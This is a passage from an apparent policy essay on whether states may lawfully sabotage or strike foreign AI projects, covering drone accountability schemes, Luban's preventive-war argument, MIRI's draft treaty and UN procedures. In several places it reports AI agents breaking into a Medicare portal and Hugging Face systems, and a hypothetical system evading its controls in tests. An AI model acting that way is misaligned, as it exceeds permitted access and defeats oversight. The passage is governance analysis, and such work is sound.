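Buchanan and Keohane saw a similar problem with drones. A drone strike costs its user little and can be hard to trace, so they feared that states would violate other countries' sovereignty, use force too readily and conceal the killing of civilians. In 2015 they proposed a Drone Accountability Regime, summarized in *It’s Time for an International Drone Accountability Regime* in Just Security. They thought the major powers would not sign a binding treaty, so they designed an informal arrangement modelled on the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that has coordinated limits on missile exports since 1987.

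An assembly of states would discuss complaints, and a council of non-governmental organizations, including the ICRC, would publicize abuses. An independent ombudsperson would investigate particular strikes. Before using drones, a state would seek the consent of the country concerned where feasible, and would publish its criteria for choosing targets. Within two weeks of a strike, it would have to explain publicly why it acted and, if it lacked consent, why it could not get it.

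The ombudsperson has a precedent in a post the Security Council created in 2009 to hear from people who said it had wrongly put them on its list of terrorists. The first holder, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost, had no army or power to punish governments, but she obtained information from them and had removed 26 people from the list by 2013.

A version for sabotage could require A to publish its policy and, before each operation, give the ombudsperson a sealed file with its evidence, its aim and the harm it expected. A could then refuse for a time to confirm or deny the operation. American agencies already answer some requests for documents this way, and according to the encyclopedia, a rule allowing such answers can pass Kant's test because the rule itself is public. On a date fixed in advance, the ombudsperson would open the file, report on it and recommend compensation. Two weeks would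 probably be too short for B's leaders to calm down, but a delay of many years would let the responsible officials leave office before the report.

The sealed file would stop A from inventing a better justification after it knew the outcome. The ombudsperson could also help when A was innocent. If B suspected sabotage after an accident, an independent finding that A was not involved would be more credible than A's own denial, provided the ombudsperson had enough access to A's records.

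But publishing everything might do harm. Carson and Allison Carnegie found that the United States has kept quiet about some countries' nuclear programmes, including Israel's, because it feared that exposure would lead others to seek weapons. A report showing how close B had come to superintelligence might similarly encourage other countries to race. The ombudsperson could reasonably leave out technical details, but not the fact that the operation took place or the judgment on it.

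Janina Dill, a scholar of the laws of war, criticized the drone proposal in *The Informal Regulation of Drones and the Formal Legal Regulation of War* (2015). She argued that an informal rule weaker than existing law would undermine that law. States would be less likely to accept a stricter rule, and it would be unclear why it should apply only to drones. A rule identical to the law would seem redundant. She allowed that if drones did raise unique problems, special rules might make sense, for instance by getting states to comply better with their existing obligations.

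Buchanan and Keohane's proposal contains a reply. They thought public criteria and investigations would make states obey the existing laws of war more often, and they did not want an exception to those laws. They argued against holding out for a binding treaty by pointing to the ban on landmines, which the United States, Russia, China and other major users or potential users had not joined. In their view, rejecting an informal arrangement because it fell short of a treaty would give up something good for something unattainable.

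The reply is fairly convincing for drones, since a strike can be lawful when the country concerned consents or a war is under way. Dill's first objection is more serious for sabotage, because B would never consent and destructive sabotage in peacetime may breach the UN Charter. A published procedure could therefore look like permission to break the law. It would have to state that following it does not make an operation lawful, and that A still owes B whatever the law requires.

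The regime would also depend on states reporting themselves. People can usually see that a drone strike has happened, even if they do not know who ordered it. Sabotage can go unnoticed, so A could report the operations it was proud of and hide the rest. Buchanan and Keohane expected China, Russia and Israel to stay out of the drone regime at first. If China refused to join one for sabotage, the United States would probably stay out too, because joining would mean opening its files on operations against China without getting the same in return.

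## Could every state accept a rule permitting strikes on dangerous AI projects?

If state A may attack a dangerous AI project in state B, then B may attack an equally dangerous project in A, unless A can point to a relevant difference. A rule is universalizable if states could accept it knowing that every other state may act on it too. This test is stricter than the publicity condition, which a superpower might meet while denying other states the same right.

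A proposed rule can fail this test in two ways. Its supporters may refuse to let other states apply it to them, in which case they want a privilege for themselves. Or they may sincerely accept that other states can use it against them, but so many states would use it that everyone would be worse off.

### Luban's argument

David Luban worries mainly about how many wars a rule would allow. In *Preventive War* (2004), he judges a rule by what would happen if most states followed it most of the time. He considers a simple rule that lets a state attack an emerging threat whenever fighting now is better for it than waiting until the enemy is about to attack. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Henry Kissinger, a former American secretary of state, warned against making prevention a universal principle because it would entitle India and Pakistan to attack each other. Luban adds other pairs of rivals,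 including North Korea and Japan, Ethiopia and Eritrea, and the two superpowers during the Cold War.

Luban's second concern is that governments are especially bad at judging distant threats. Reasonable officials disagree about them, people seldom think clearly when the stakes are high, and the rival's own leaders may not know what they will do in a few years. Dishonest governments could also exaggerate a threat, but Luban puts less weight on this because his other objections apply even when every government is honest.

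He also argues that the rule would create new threats. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which I may have to shoot my rival in self-defence to stop him from shooting me in self-defence. Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, considers the danger more serious than Luban does. Shue reasons that where states rarely attack first, each can wait more safely, and its waiting makes it safer for its rivals to wait. Once everyone may attack first, each state has more reason to fear the others.

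Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a state would suffer 10 units of harm if its rival attacked first and 3 if it started the war itself. If it sees a 5% chance that its rival will attack, the expected harm from waiting is 0.5, so it waits. If a permissive rule raises that chance to 40%, the expected harm rises to 4, and attacking looks better. The rival can do the same calculation, which raises the chance again.

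Buchanan, whom Banta quotes, answers that such worries are a "reason to be very cautious" and do not justify a ban. Logically, he is right, because Luban's argument counts against a rule that lets each state decide for itself. Choosing between a complete ban and the narrow permission in *The Preventive Use of Force* requires comparing the justified wars that a ban would prevent with the unjustified wars that the institutions would fail to stop.

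But caution alone does not answer Luban, because a government judging its own case will nearly always believe it has been cautious. Buchanan's reply therefore depends on the institutions.

### If every state may judge for itself

If any state were permitted to strike an AI project it judged catastrophic, a government that feared advanced AI would look first at the United States, which has the most capable public models in 2026. It could cite the breach of a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an agent built by OpenAI broke into the portal in June and opened files that were not public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 July and said the company had taken too long to reveal it, according to *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts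 rebuke from Albanese* (AsiaOne, 2026). He also described the hack in a speech at the United Nations, and three other government systems may have been affected, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

The OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal did little harm, and nothing close to a global catastrophe. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, and Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). But under this rule, a foreign government could justify a strike by judging that OpenAI's next system could do something far worse. China or Russia could cite the breach and its late disclosure to claim a right to strike American data centres. Iran could have given the same reason for hitting Amazon's sites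 in the Gulf. The rule would also create a problem known as the unilateralist's curse, because with so many governments judging each project, the most alarmed one would decide whether a strike took place.

If a Chinese company's agent had broken into an American health portal and the company had been slow to admit it, some Americans who favour strikes on Chinese data centres would probably call this proof that China's developers had lost control. To be consistent, they would have to let Beijing draw the same conclusion from the Medicare breach, and it is hard to imagine an American government accepting that. The CNAS report's proposal would be easier to apply to every state, because it recommends only an exercise on stopping Chinese AGI, and Washington could hardly object if Beijing held one on stopping American AGI. Yudkowsky could accept a reversal of roles more easily than most, since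 his ban would close American projects too.

Chinese officials have rejected American warnings without relying on the Medicare breach. In a September essay on slowing AI development, Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips to China. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry responded with hostility. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that the Chinese government dismisses talk of AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering" and worries more that people will use AI to tear society apart. These replies concerned safety warnings and chip controls, not strikes, but a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated would probably treat a right to strike over it as a pretext.

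Some people in China fear American AI for a different reason. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu fears a future in which a few technology companies hold most resources and only a tiny minority can use the best AI, and he particularly does not want Anthropic to control it. He proposes making the most advanced AI open and cheap for everyone, and he does not call for attacks. One researcher's post is poor evidence of what the Chinese government thinks. But his fear closely resembles the American fear of Chinese dominance, and a Chinese government that shared it could use this rule to justify strikes on Anthropic or OpenAI.

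### If a measurable threshold decides

A public, measurable threshold would deal with part of Luban's objection. If the rule let any state strike a project that used more than a stated amount of computing power, governments would argue less about whether a project qualified, and a developer could stay safe by staying below the limit. Shue's analysis supports this, since he warns that when a policy of attacking first is vague, or the attacker's practice is wider than its policy, people who were never the intended targets begin to fear attack and gain a reason to strike first themselves.

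The choice of number would still favour some states over others. Most of the largest known sites are in the United States, so a low limit would expose mainly American companies. American negotiators would prefer a limit above the size of their own sites, but those sites would soon outgrow it. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, a limit of one million chips, more than three times the record of June 2025, would have lasted about a year. The first companies to cross it would probably be American. China, which has more trouble buying advanced chips, might gladly agree to such a limit, and the United States might then prefer one based on something other than the number of chips.

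A threshold could instead depend on what AI systems do. States might agree that a developer becomes a target once its system breaks into a foreign government's computers. OpenAI would have crossed that line in 2026 with a breach of health statistics, yet almost nobody would think this justified bombing its data centres. The threshold would have to match the danger more closely, for example by counting only systems that their developers had tried and failed to shut down. But outsiders would struggle to verify this.

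Even with a perfect measure, states could use the rule selectively, because it would permit strikes without requiring them. A state could attack a rival's project above the limit and ignore an ally's, or its own. A duty to stop every project above the limit would remove that choice, but few governments would accept it, because it could oblige the United States, for example, to attack a British data centre.

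A simple way to test a government's sincerity is to ask whether it would still support the threshold if its own companies were certain to cross it first. A state that would still support it would have a good reason to stop those companies itself, and would be in a much stronger position to ask other states to stop theirs.

### If only an authorized body may permit a strike

Another rule would allow a state to strike only if an international body had authorized it. The body might hear evidence from any government, so Australia could bring a complaint about OpenAI on the same terms as the United States could about a Chinese company. Of the three rules, this one best meets Luban's objections, because an alarmed government could not act on its own judgment and its rivals would have less reason to fear a sudden attack.

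If an international body had to authorize strikes, its membership would determine who could use force against whom. The Security Council, for example, could authorize force only against countries that had neither a veto nor a protector with one. All states would be subject to the same procedure, but the two countries most likely to build dangerous AI would be safe from authorized strikes. A smaller country with an ambitious AI project could fairly object that it had accepted a risk that the leading powers had not.

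Limiting membership to trustworthy states would cause a similar problem. A rule excluding countries whose AI companies had recently broken into foreign government systems would exclude the United States. Lister thinks Buchanan's human rights test would too. Any standard of conduct strict enough to exclude rivals may, if applied honestly, also exclude some of the states that proposed it.

In practice, the permission could apply to every state only if members of the body authorizing strikes accepted rulings against themselves. The United States is very unlikely to let foreign governments authorize an air strike on Virginia, and China is very unlikely to accept one on its own territory. Each might more readily accept an order to admit inspectors or suspend a training run if the other were equally bound.

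### Are responsible developers different?

Defenders of a one-sided right might reply that American developers publish safety research and answer to courts and a free press, so a strike on a careless Chinese company would set no precedent for a strike on a careful American one. This would be a good reply if the difference were real, because a universal rule need only treat similar cases alike.

For it to succeed, someone other than the developers would have to define and test for responsible conduct, and American companies would have to pass. The Medicare breach makes it harder to assume they would. Beijing can also claim to be the responsible party. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining whoever was responsible. Those measures might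 fail against a system that had copied itself abroad, but American companies have not proved that their own would work.

Another version of the reply concerns what the winner would do with its power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a moral case for one country winning the race depends on its victory being much better for the whole world, perhaps because liberal democracies would be less likely to abuse their dominance. Many people in other democracies may believe this. But the argument doesn't address loss of control, since a system that nobody can control is no safer when an elected government hosts it. Countries that don't trust the United States would also have to accept the argument, and Liu plainly doesn't.

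Luban does accept one difference in kind between states, and would permit preventive war against rogue states that pose a grave threat. He discusses Nazi Germany, whose leader had preached and practised aggression for years before the war. An accidental AI catastrophe would not qualify, because Luban requires that the threat's gravity come from the target's deliberate conduct. To keep such wars rare, he also allows only the threatened state to fight, not third parties. But a danger to all humanity threatens every state, so this restriction would exclude none.

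Shue allows a similar exception for what he calls predatory terrorists, who will try to kill us whatever we do. Threatening them cannot make them more hostile, so the vicious circle does not arise. An AI that had already escaped human control might be like this, but the government of the country where it was built would not be, because it would respond to an attack and might have stopped the project if other countries had offered it something in return.

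### Is MAIM already symmetrical?

Supporters of MAIM can say that their proposal passes the test, because every state has the same incentive to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, including a bid by the United States.

But states can share an incentive to sabotage each other's projects without accepting that others have a right to do so. Two armed robbers may each have a reason to shoot first, but neither has consented to being shot. The reply would succeed only if American supporters of MAIM agreed that China would be entitled to sabotage an American company under the same conditions. American companies may well be the first to cross Hendrycks and Khoja's line of fully automated AI research, so China might be the first state with a claim to act. Anyone who would call Chinese sabotage of an American company an act of war, but the same act against a Chinese company deterrence, has not accepted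 a symmetrical rule.

The two countries would also have to be about equally vulnerable, or the stronger one could enforce the arrangement on the other without being subject to it. Other countries would still have no say, even though their hospitals and banks might depend on the data centres the two powers were threatening.

### A right that only strong states can use

One could also reply that Luban exaggerates how many wars a general permission would cause. Nearly two hundred states might hold the right to strike, but very few could reach a data centre in the United States or China, and most of those would fear retaliation.

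This reply holds only if attacks remain difficult and the few states capable of them are unlikely to fight. But Iran and Ukraine have both hit data centres with drones, and a cyberattack may need no aircraft. The capable states also include the main competitors in AI, whose wars would be the most destructive. Even a single war between China and the United States could make the rule a very bad one.

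The right is also less fair because few states could use it. Luban warns that a policy of attacking rivals whenever they try to grow stronger pushes powerful states towards endless violent suppression of weaker ones. A small country would gain a legal right it could not use and become a lawful target for states able to strike. It could reasonably reject the rule unless the rule also let it start an investigation and required stronger states to respond to the findings. Australia, for example, responded to the Medicare breach with a speech and a complaint to OpenAI's chief executive. The right to start an investigation would be much more useful to it than permission to strike an ally.

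## Could a treaty limiting AI be enforced by force against states that never signed?

States could agree on limits to AI and use force only to uphold them, as Yudkowsky suggested in 2023, rather than claim a general right to strike dangerous AI projects. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, have since proposed a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its fifteen articles would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

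### The draft treaty

The United States and China would lead the coalition as the only initial members of its Executive Council. The Council would make decisions by consensus, so each would have a veto. A technical body under the Council would track chips, coordinate inspections and adjust the limits. Any country could join the treaty, but the two founders would decide who else got a seat on the Council.

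The draft treaty limits the arithmetic used in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs need no approval. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling below the level of leading models in 2025, when training DeepSeek-V3 had already taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Companies could keep running models they had already built, but could not retrain them heavily.

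A cap on training computation would soon fail without limits on research, because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given capability about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP could match one that needed 8 × 10^25 FLOP four years earlier. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into more powerful or efficient general-purpose AI, while allowing narrower work such as medical diagnosis.

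To verify compliance, governments would move every cluster with the power of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored sites. Sixteen of these chips would need about two years to reach the treaty's ceiling. Inspectors would check how the larger clusters were used, interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a Council request, but the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory.

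### What Article XII permits

Article XII covers "Protective Actions", which include force. It bases these on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, on the ground that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party and might be impossible to stop later.

Under the draft treaty, any party may act alone, without a prior vote, if there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is breaking the limits to develop superintelligence or is about to. The target need not have joined the treaty. The draft presumes that any unauthorized project above the limits aims at superintelligence, which makes that aim easier to show. Suppose a company in B, which never signed, trains an ordinary chatbot on 1,600 H100 chips. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the training would cross the ceiling in about a week, and A could treat it as an attempt to build superintelligence.

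A should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. But it may skip these steps in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", and a government that fears a training run will usually think time is short. The text also doesn't require A to hold back if the Security Council refuses its appeal.

The permitted actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. Attackers must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This is weaker than the law of armed conflict, which limits civilian harm even when that means the mission fails. Other limits are stricter. An attacker may not use the action to take territory or change a government, and must stop once the threat is gone. It must also publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping as soon as security permits.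 The other parties promise not to retaliate, and not to treat a measured action as aggression.

Afterwards the Executive Council reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If it finds against A, it can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions against A. Buchanan and Keohane's 2004 scheme leaves this review to an impartial body, but here the reviewers would be the United States and China, and either could block a finding against itself. B could not file a complaint, because only parties may do so, and the article does not provide for compensation. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published another version, Article XII, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It also requires the Council to report each review to a conference of all the parties, which would make a biased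 verdict more embarrassing but would not overturn it.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar treaties often leave the possibility of force unstated. They state it explicitly because they think the threat is central to making the treaty work, and because written rules can help prevent abuse. They want air strikes to be a last resort, after diplomacy has failed, but think the option must exist because some leaders may wrongly believe that a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them. According to MIRI's *Summary*, signatories would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders themselves, but they would have to assist reasonable measures by others, or at least not impede them.

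### A defensive coalition

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the treaty to wartime alliances between rivals. Britain and the United States fought beside the Soviet Union against Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. MIRI expects the United States and China to cooperate similarly if their leaders come to see superintelligence as at least as serious a threat as the Nazis. It also argues that some powerful actors will want the promised wealth and power too much to be deterred, so the coalition must make it impossible for them to build superintelligence.

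This comparison helps explain why two rivals might sign the treaty, but not why they would be entitled to attack a country that stays out. The Allies were entitled to fight Germany and Japan because those countries had attacked others. B has attacked nobody, and MIRI admits that superintelligence is not an external threat in the way a hostile state is. A closer parallel is Iran, which was neutral in August 1941 when Britain and the Soviet Union invaded it, partly to secure its oil and a supply route. The coalition's just cause against Germany did not mean Iran had done anything to forfeit its neutrality.

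### Why the treaty cannot bind outsiders

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. Under Article 35, an outside state takes on an obligation only by expressly accepting it in writing. A matching rule covers treaties that involve international organizations, and *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a legal commentary, treats it as expressing a fundamental principle of international law.

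The rule protects every country from laws that others make without it. If the United States and China could authorise strikes on Indian data centres by treaty, India and twenty other states could authorise strikes on American data centres in the same way. Each group might believe that it was protecting humanity.

The parties also cannot exempt themselves by treaty from the UN Charter's ban on force. Under Article 103, members' Charter duties override their duties under any other treaty. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, meaning a rule that states may not set aside by agreement, and most lawyers count the ban on aggression as one. A's partners could promise not to call A's strike on B aggression, but B would have made no such promise and would keep its right of self-defence.

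Article XII therefore adds little to A's legal case against B, because the treaty cannot permit a strike that the right of self-defence doesn't already allow. MIRI's summary describes Article XII as acknowledging a right that states already have, but on most readings of that right, A would still have to show that an armed attack was at least imminent.

Under Article 38 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty's rule can come to bind states that never signed it if it becomes custom, meaning that states generally follow it and regard it as law. But a state that has objected from the start is usually exempt, and B probably would have objected. Even if custom did forbid B's training run, the breach alone would not permit armed force. Other states could respond only with peaceful countermeasures, such as suspending their own obligations to B.

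Some Protective Actions may not need B's consent. Countries can refuse to sell B chips or to buy its AI services, subject to their trade agreements. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* argues that carefully designed cyber sabotage of China's AI development could avoid breaching the ban on force and, depending on the method, the rule against intervention. If so, A might have some lawful options short of a strike.

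A could not solve the problem by threatening to bomb B unless B signed, because Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids a treaty that a state signs because of an unlawful threat of force. The governments that negotiated the Convention condemned economic pressure in a separate declaration but did not make it a ground for voiding a treaty.

### The Security Council

The one clear legal basis for using force against B is Security Council authorization under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. B's lack of consent to the treaty is much less of a problem here, because every UN member has agreed, in Article 25, to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council could declare large training runs a threat to the peace, apply the treaty's limits to every member, order B to stop, and authorize force if B refused.

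The treaty might make Security Council authorization easier to get. A Council vote on AI is hard to imagine while the United States and China, which both hold vetoes, are racing. If both had signed the treaty, they would have a reason to support action against an outsider. France, Russia or Britain could still veto it to protect itself or a friend, and the resolution would need nine votes. But if the two strongest AI powers could not persuade seven other members, that would be a good reason to doubt their evidence.

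MIRI's team includes an appeal to the UN Security Council among the steps to take before using force. Against a state that never signed, the Council would have to authorize the force.

### How states have enforced nuclear rules

North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA reported it to the Security Council the next month, but the Council took no action. Five days after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, the Council adopted Resolution 1718 under Chapter VII. The resolution banned trade in major weapons and nuclear equipment with North Korea, and ordered the country to give up its nuclear weapons and behave as if the treaty still bound it.

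Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for keeping a state subject to Protective Actions after it withdraws from their treaty. It supports a more limited claim, because the Security Council, not the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, imposed the duty, and it chose sanctions rather than force. When India and Pakistan, which had never joined the treaty, tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the Council condemned the tests and urged both countries to join, but imposed no sanctions.

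In Resolution 1540 (2004), the UN Security Council ordered all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups by passing laws and controlling exports. Pakistan, then on the Council, voted for it although it had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar resolution on AI could require every government to license companies' large training runs. But Resolution 1540 did not restrict states' own arsenals or authorize force, and Pakistan might have opposed it if it had.

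States have also stopped shipments with the consent of the countries involved. In December 2002 the Spanish navy boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but the United States let the cargo go because no law barred Yemen from buying it. The next year, the United States and ten other countries launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members search suspicious cargo under their own laws. The United States also signed agreements with countries such as Liberia and Panama, where much of the world's shipping is registered. Some of these agreements let it board a ship if the flag state does not answer a request within two hours. Even against North Korea, the UN Security Council in 2009 called for inspections on the high seas only with the flag state's consent.

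This method suits AI chips because they are physical goods from a few suppliers, but it would do little against a country that already had them. Nuclear enforcement also has a poor record against determined governments. North Korea has tested at least five more weapons since 2006. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions failed there, and argue that the world could tolerate a few new nuclear states but not one uncontrolled superintelligence. This is their best argument for a stricter regime. It shows that failure would be worse with AI than with nuclear weapons, but not that the treaty's members have the right to decide for everyone else.

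### Consent in advance

The same problem of consent led Buchanan and Keohane to revise their 2004 proposal that a coalition of democracies hear cases the Security Council blocked. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011), they still deny that the Council has the sole right to authorize force, since it has failed to stop atrocities such as the Rwandan genocide. But they conclude only that states may try to build a better institution, provided it has a reasonable chance of working and an acceptably low risk of doing harm.

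The two scholars now doubt that a democratic coalition meets this condition. Elected leaders answer to their own voters, not to the foreigners an intervention might kill, and can pass off national interests as humanitarian ones. Holding the coalition accountable before and after an intervention could reduce these dangers, but not the hostility of the states left out. One of the scholars heard Chinese participants at meetings in Shanghai and Beijing in 2007 reject the idea vehemently. An American draft for such a coalition had its members promise not to use force against each other while claiming a right to use it elsewhere. Excluded states might close their airspace, form rival alliances, or stop cooperating on trade and climate change.

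MIRI's coalition would avoid part of this problem because it would include China from the start. But Russia, India or Brazil could resent a body run by the United States and China as much as China resented a club of democracies.

Under Buchanan and Keohane's alternative, a precommitment regime, an elected government signs a contract authorizing states of its choice to intervene on its territory if, for example, a violent coup removes it. The contract states what would trigger an intervention, who would act, and how they would be held accountable before and afterwards. The Security Council could void the contract with nine votes and no veto. A fragile democracy might sign to deter its own army, or to ensure that any intervention did not come from a predatory neighbour. Buchanan and Keohane thought the idea most useful in Africa, where between 21% and 31% of constitutional changes of leader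 had been followed by an attempted coup within four years.

A state that joins an AI treaty could similarly agree that, if inspectors confirm a banned training run and its government refuses to stop it, named partners may disable the site. If the state broke its promise, it could not fairly complain that others had imposed a rule on it. This prior consent is the best defence of Article XII as it applies to the treaty's members.

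Buchanan and Keohane's contract protects a government from people who overthrow it, but the government that signed an AI treaty would probably be the one to break it. Their contract also lets a legitimate government revoke its consent at will. If an AI treaty did the same, a government could withdraw on the day inspectors found its secret project. MIRI's draft prevents this by requiring a year's notice, during which the departing state must give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable. A state could reasonably accept such terms, though lawyers disagree about whether old consent can justify force that the current government opposes. But the draft goes too far by keeping the state exposed to Protective Actions indefinitely. Once the year is over and the clusters are gone, the former member has kept its promise and should be treated like any other state outside the treaty.

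Vague consent to the use of force is also dangerous. A 1960 treaty allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey to take "action" to restore the constitutional order in Cyprus. Turkey relied on it when it invaded in 1974 after a coup backed by the Greek military government, and its troops are still there. Article XII of the proposed AI treaty forbids permanent occupation, but it lets each party decide for itself whether the evidence is good enough to justify action.

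A government that consents in advance to enforcement gives up its own right to object, but it cannot give up the right to life of the people who work in its data centres. Advance consent is therefore a much better justification for cutting off a data centre's power than for bombing it with people inside.

The treaty gives state A no right to use force against state B, which did not sign it. It might show that many governments share A's fear, which would strengthen A's evidence, but A's right to use force would still have to come from self-defence or Security Council authorization.

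### Would fair terms make a difference?

Whether a treaty could be enforced against states that never signed would matter less if almost every country joined. MIRI suggests offering members access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, along with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. Under its proposal, outsiders would face a chip embargo, import bans on their AI services and sabotage of prohibited research. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar bargain. A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* describes access to nuclear power as compensation for countries that gave up nuclear weapons.

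Some of the draft's terms would give a country good reason to refuse. The United States and China could amend the treaty without the consent of the other members, who could only make recommendations. Their companies could keep selling the powerful models they had already trained, while countries without such models promised not to build any. Some governments would also doubt that the ban on regime change would be honored. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, written after the attack on Iran in 2026, argues that the United States treats the prohibition on force as optional. Fairer terms would give other regions a real vote, share the best existing systems, and bind the founders to the same reviews as everyone else.

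Some philosophers, including H. L. A. Hart, have held that people who benefit from others' restraint owe the same restraint in return. If B refused fair terms and the treaty prevented a catastrophe, B would still benefit. Robert Nozick objected that nobody can create a debt by giving people benefits they did not ask for. In his example, neighbours set up a public entertainment system and expect each resident to spend a day running it, including one who never agreed to. B has a weaker case than that resident, because it would be endangering its neighbours as well as declining to help them. But that is an objection to the risk B creates, and A could raise it without any treaty.

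Kant offers a more direct argument for making outsiders join. He thought that neighbors without a common law threaten one another simply by being there, so each may require the others to enter a legal order or move away. B cannot move away from a danger that would reach the whole world. But Kant refused to apply the argument to states, because a state already has its own legal order and others have no right to force it into a larger one.

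Fair terms would still strengthen A's case. If B rejected them without offering an alternative, A could more credibly say that it had tried peaceful measures, and other governments would find it easier to vote for action in the Security Council. MIRI also points out that chips wear out and that a coalition including the United States, China and their allies would control almost all the supply of new ones. The coalition could then stop most outsiders by refusing to sell them chips, which requires nobody's permission. The hard case would be a country that already had many chips, rejected a fair offer and had the support of a country with a veto. The treaty would give its members no new legal right to attack that country.

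## What would a legitimate procedure for AI look like?

Suppose an employee of the company in state B tells state A's intelligence service that an early version of the company's new system evaded its controls in tests, and that the company has begun a much larger run anyway. A accuses the company of training a system that is likely to escape. No treaty covers the case, so A tries to follow the procedure in *The Preventive Use of Force*, which includes prior authorization and later review.

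| Step | Who would act | What they would need | What exists today |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signs a contract | A diverse group of states | Agreed terms on evidence, review and a deposit | No such group or contract |
| A presents its evidence | The Security Council, with neutral experts | Access to B's company and to A's sources | Bodies that review research, and evaluators whom some companies have invited in |
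| The Council decides | Its fifteen members | Nine votes and no veto | The Council, but no accepted alternative |
| A acts within limits | A, with outside observers | A defined target and a duty to stop | The law of armed conflict, but no observers |
| Reviewers report | Independent experts | A's files, the company's records and any surviving copy of the system | No standing body |
| A pays if it was wrong | Whoever holds the deposit | Money that A can't withdraw | Precedents such as the 1981 agreements with Iran |

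### Who could check the accusation?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the best claim to neutrality. The UN General Assembly appointed its 40 members from all regions, and they do not need UN approval to publish. They have also examined a real case, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) summarizes their findings, published in September, about two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked other companies. The panel found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together outside the laboratory. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty about one as reassuring.

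The panel could explain to the Security Council why A's fear is plausible. But its reports must be non-prescriptive and non-military, and it has no power to enter a laboratory in B. Giving it that power might also weaken its authority. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such bodies lose authority if they fail to balance scientific independence with political acceptance. If a finding could lead to an air strike, governments would fight over every appointment to the panel. A separate inquiry should therefore judge accusations, using methods that the panel has published.

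The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, also reviews research on AI in general. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio told a meeting in February that a key new risk came from agents that work for long periods with internet access and less human oversight. That supports A's general concern but is not evidence about B's company.

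National AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, employ people who can test a frontier system. But the institutes belong to governments, so if A's institute confirmed the accusation and B's denied it, the Council would learn only that the two governments disagreed. China was also not among the nine countries that formed an international network of institutes with the European Union in November 2024.

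The closest thing to an inspector is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, access to their most capable internal models. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to that of employees. In November, OpenAI named four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to look for attempts by models to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, another of the four, has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to its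 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Working inside the company matters because a dangerous system can cause harm before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An inspector who reached B's company after the training run might also be too late.

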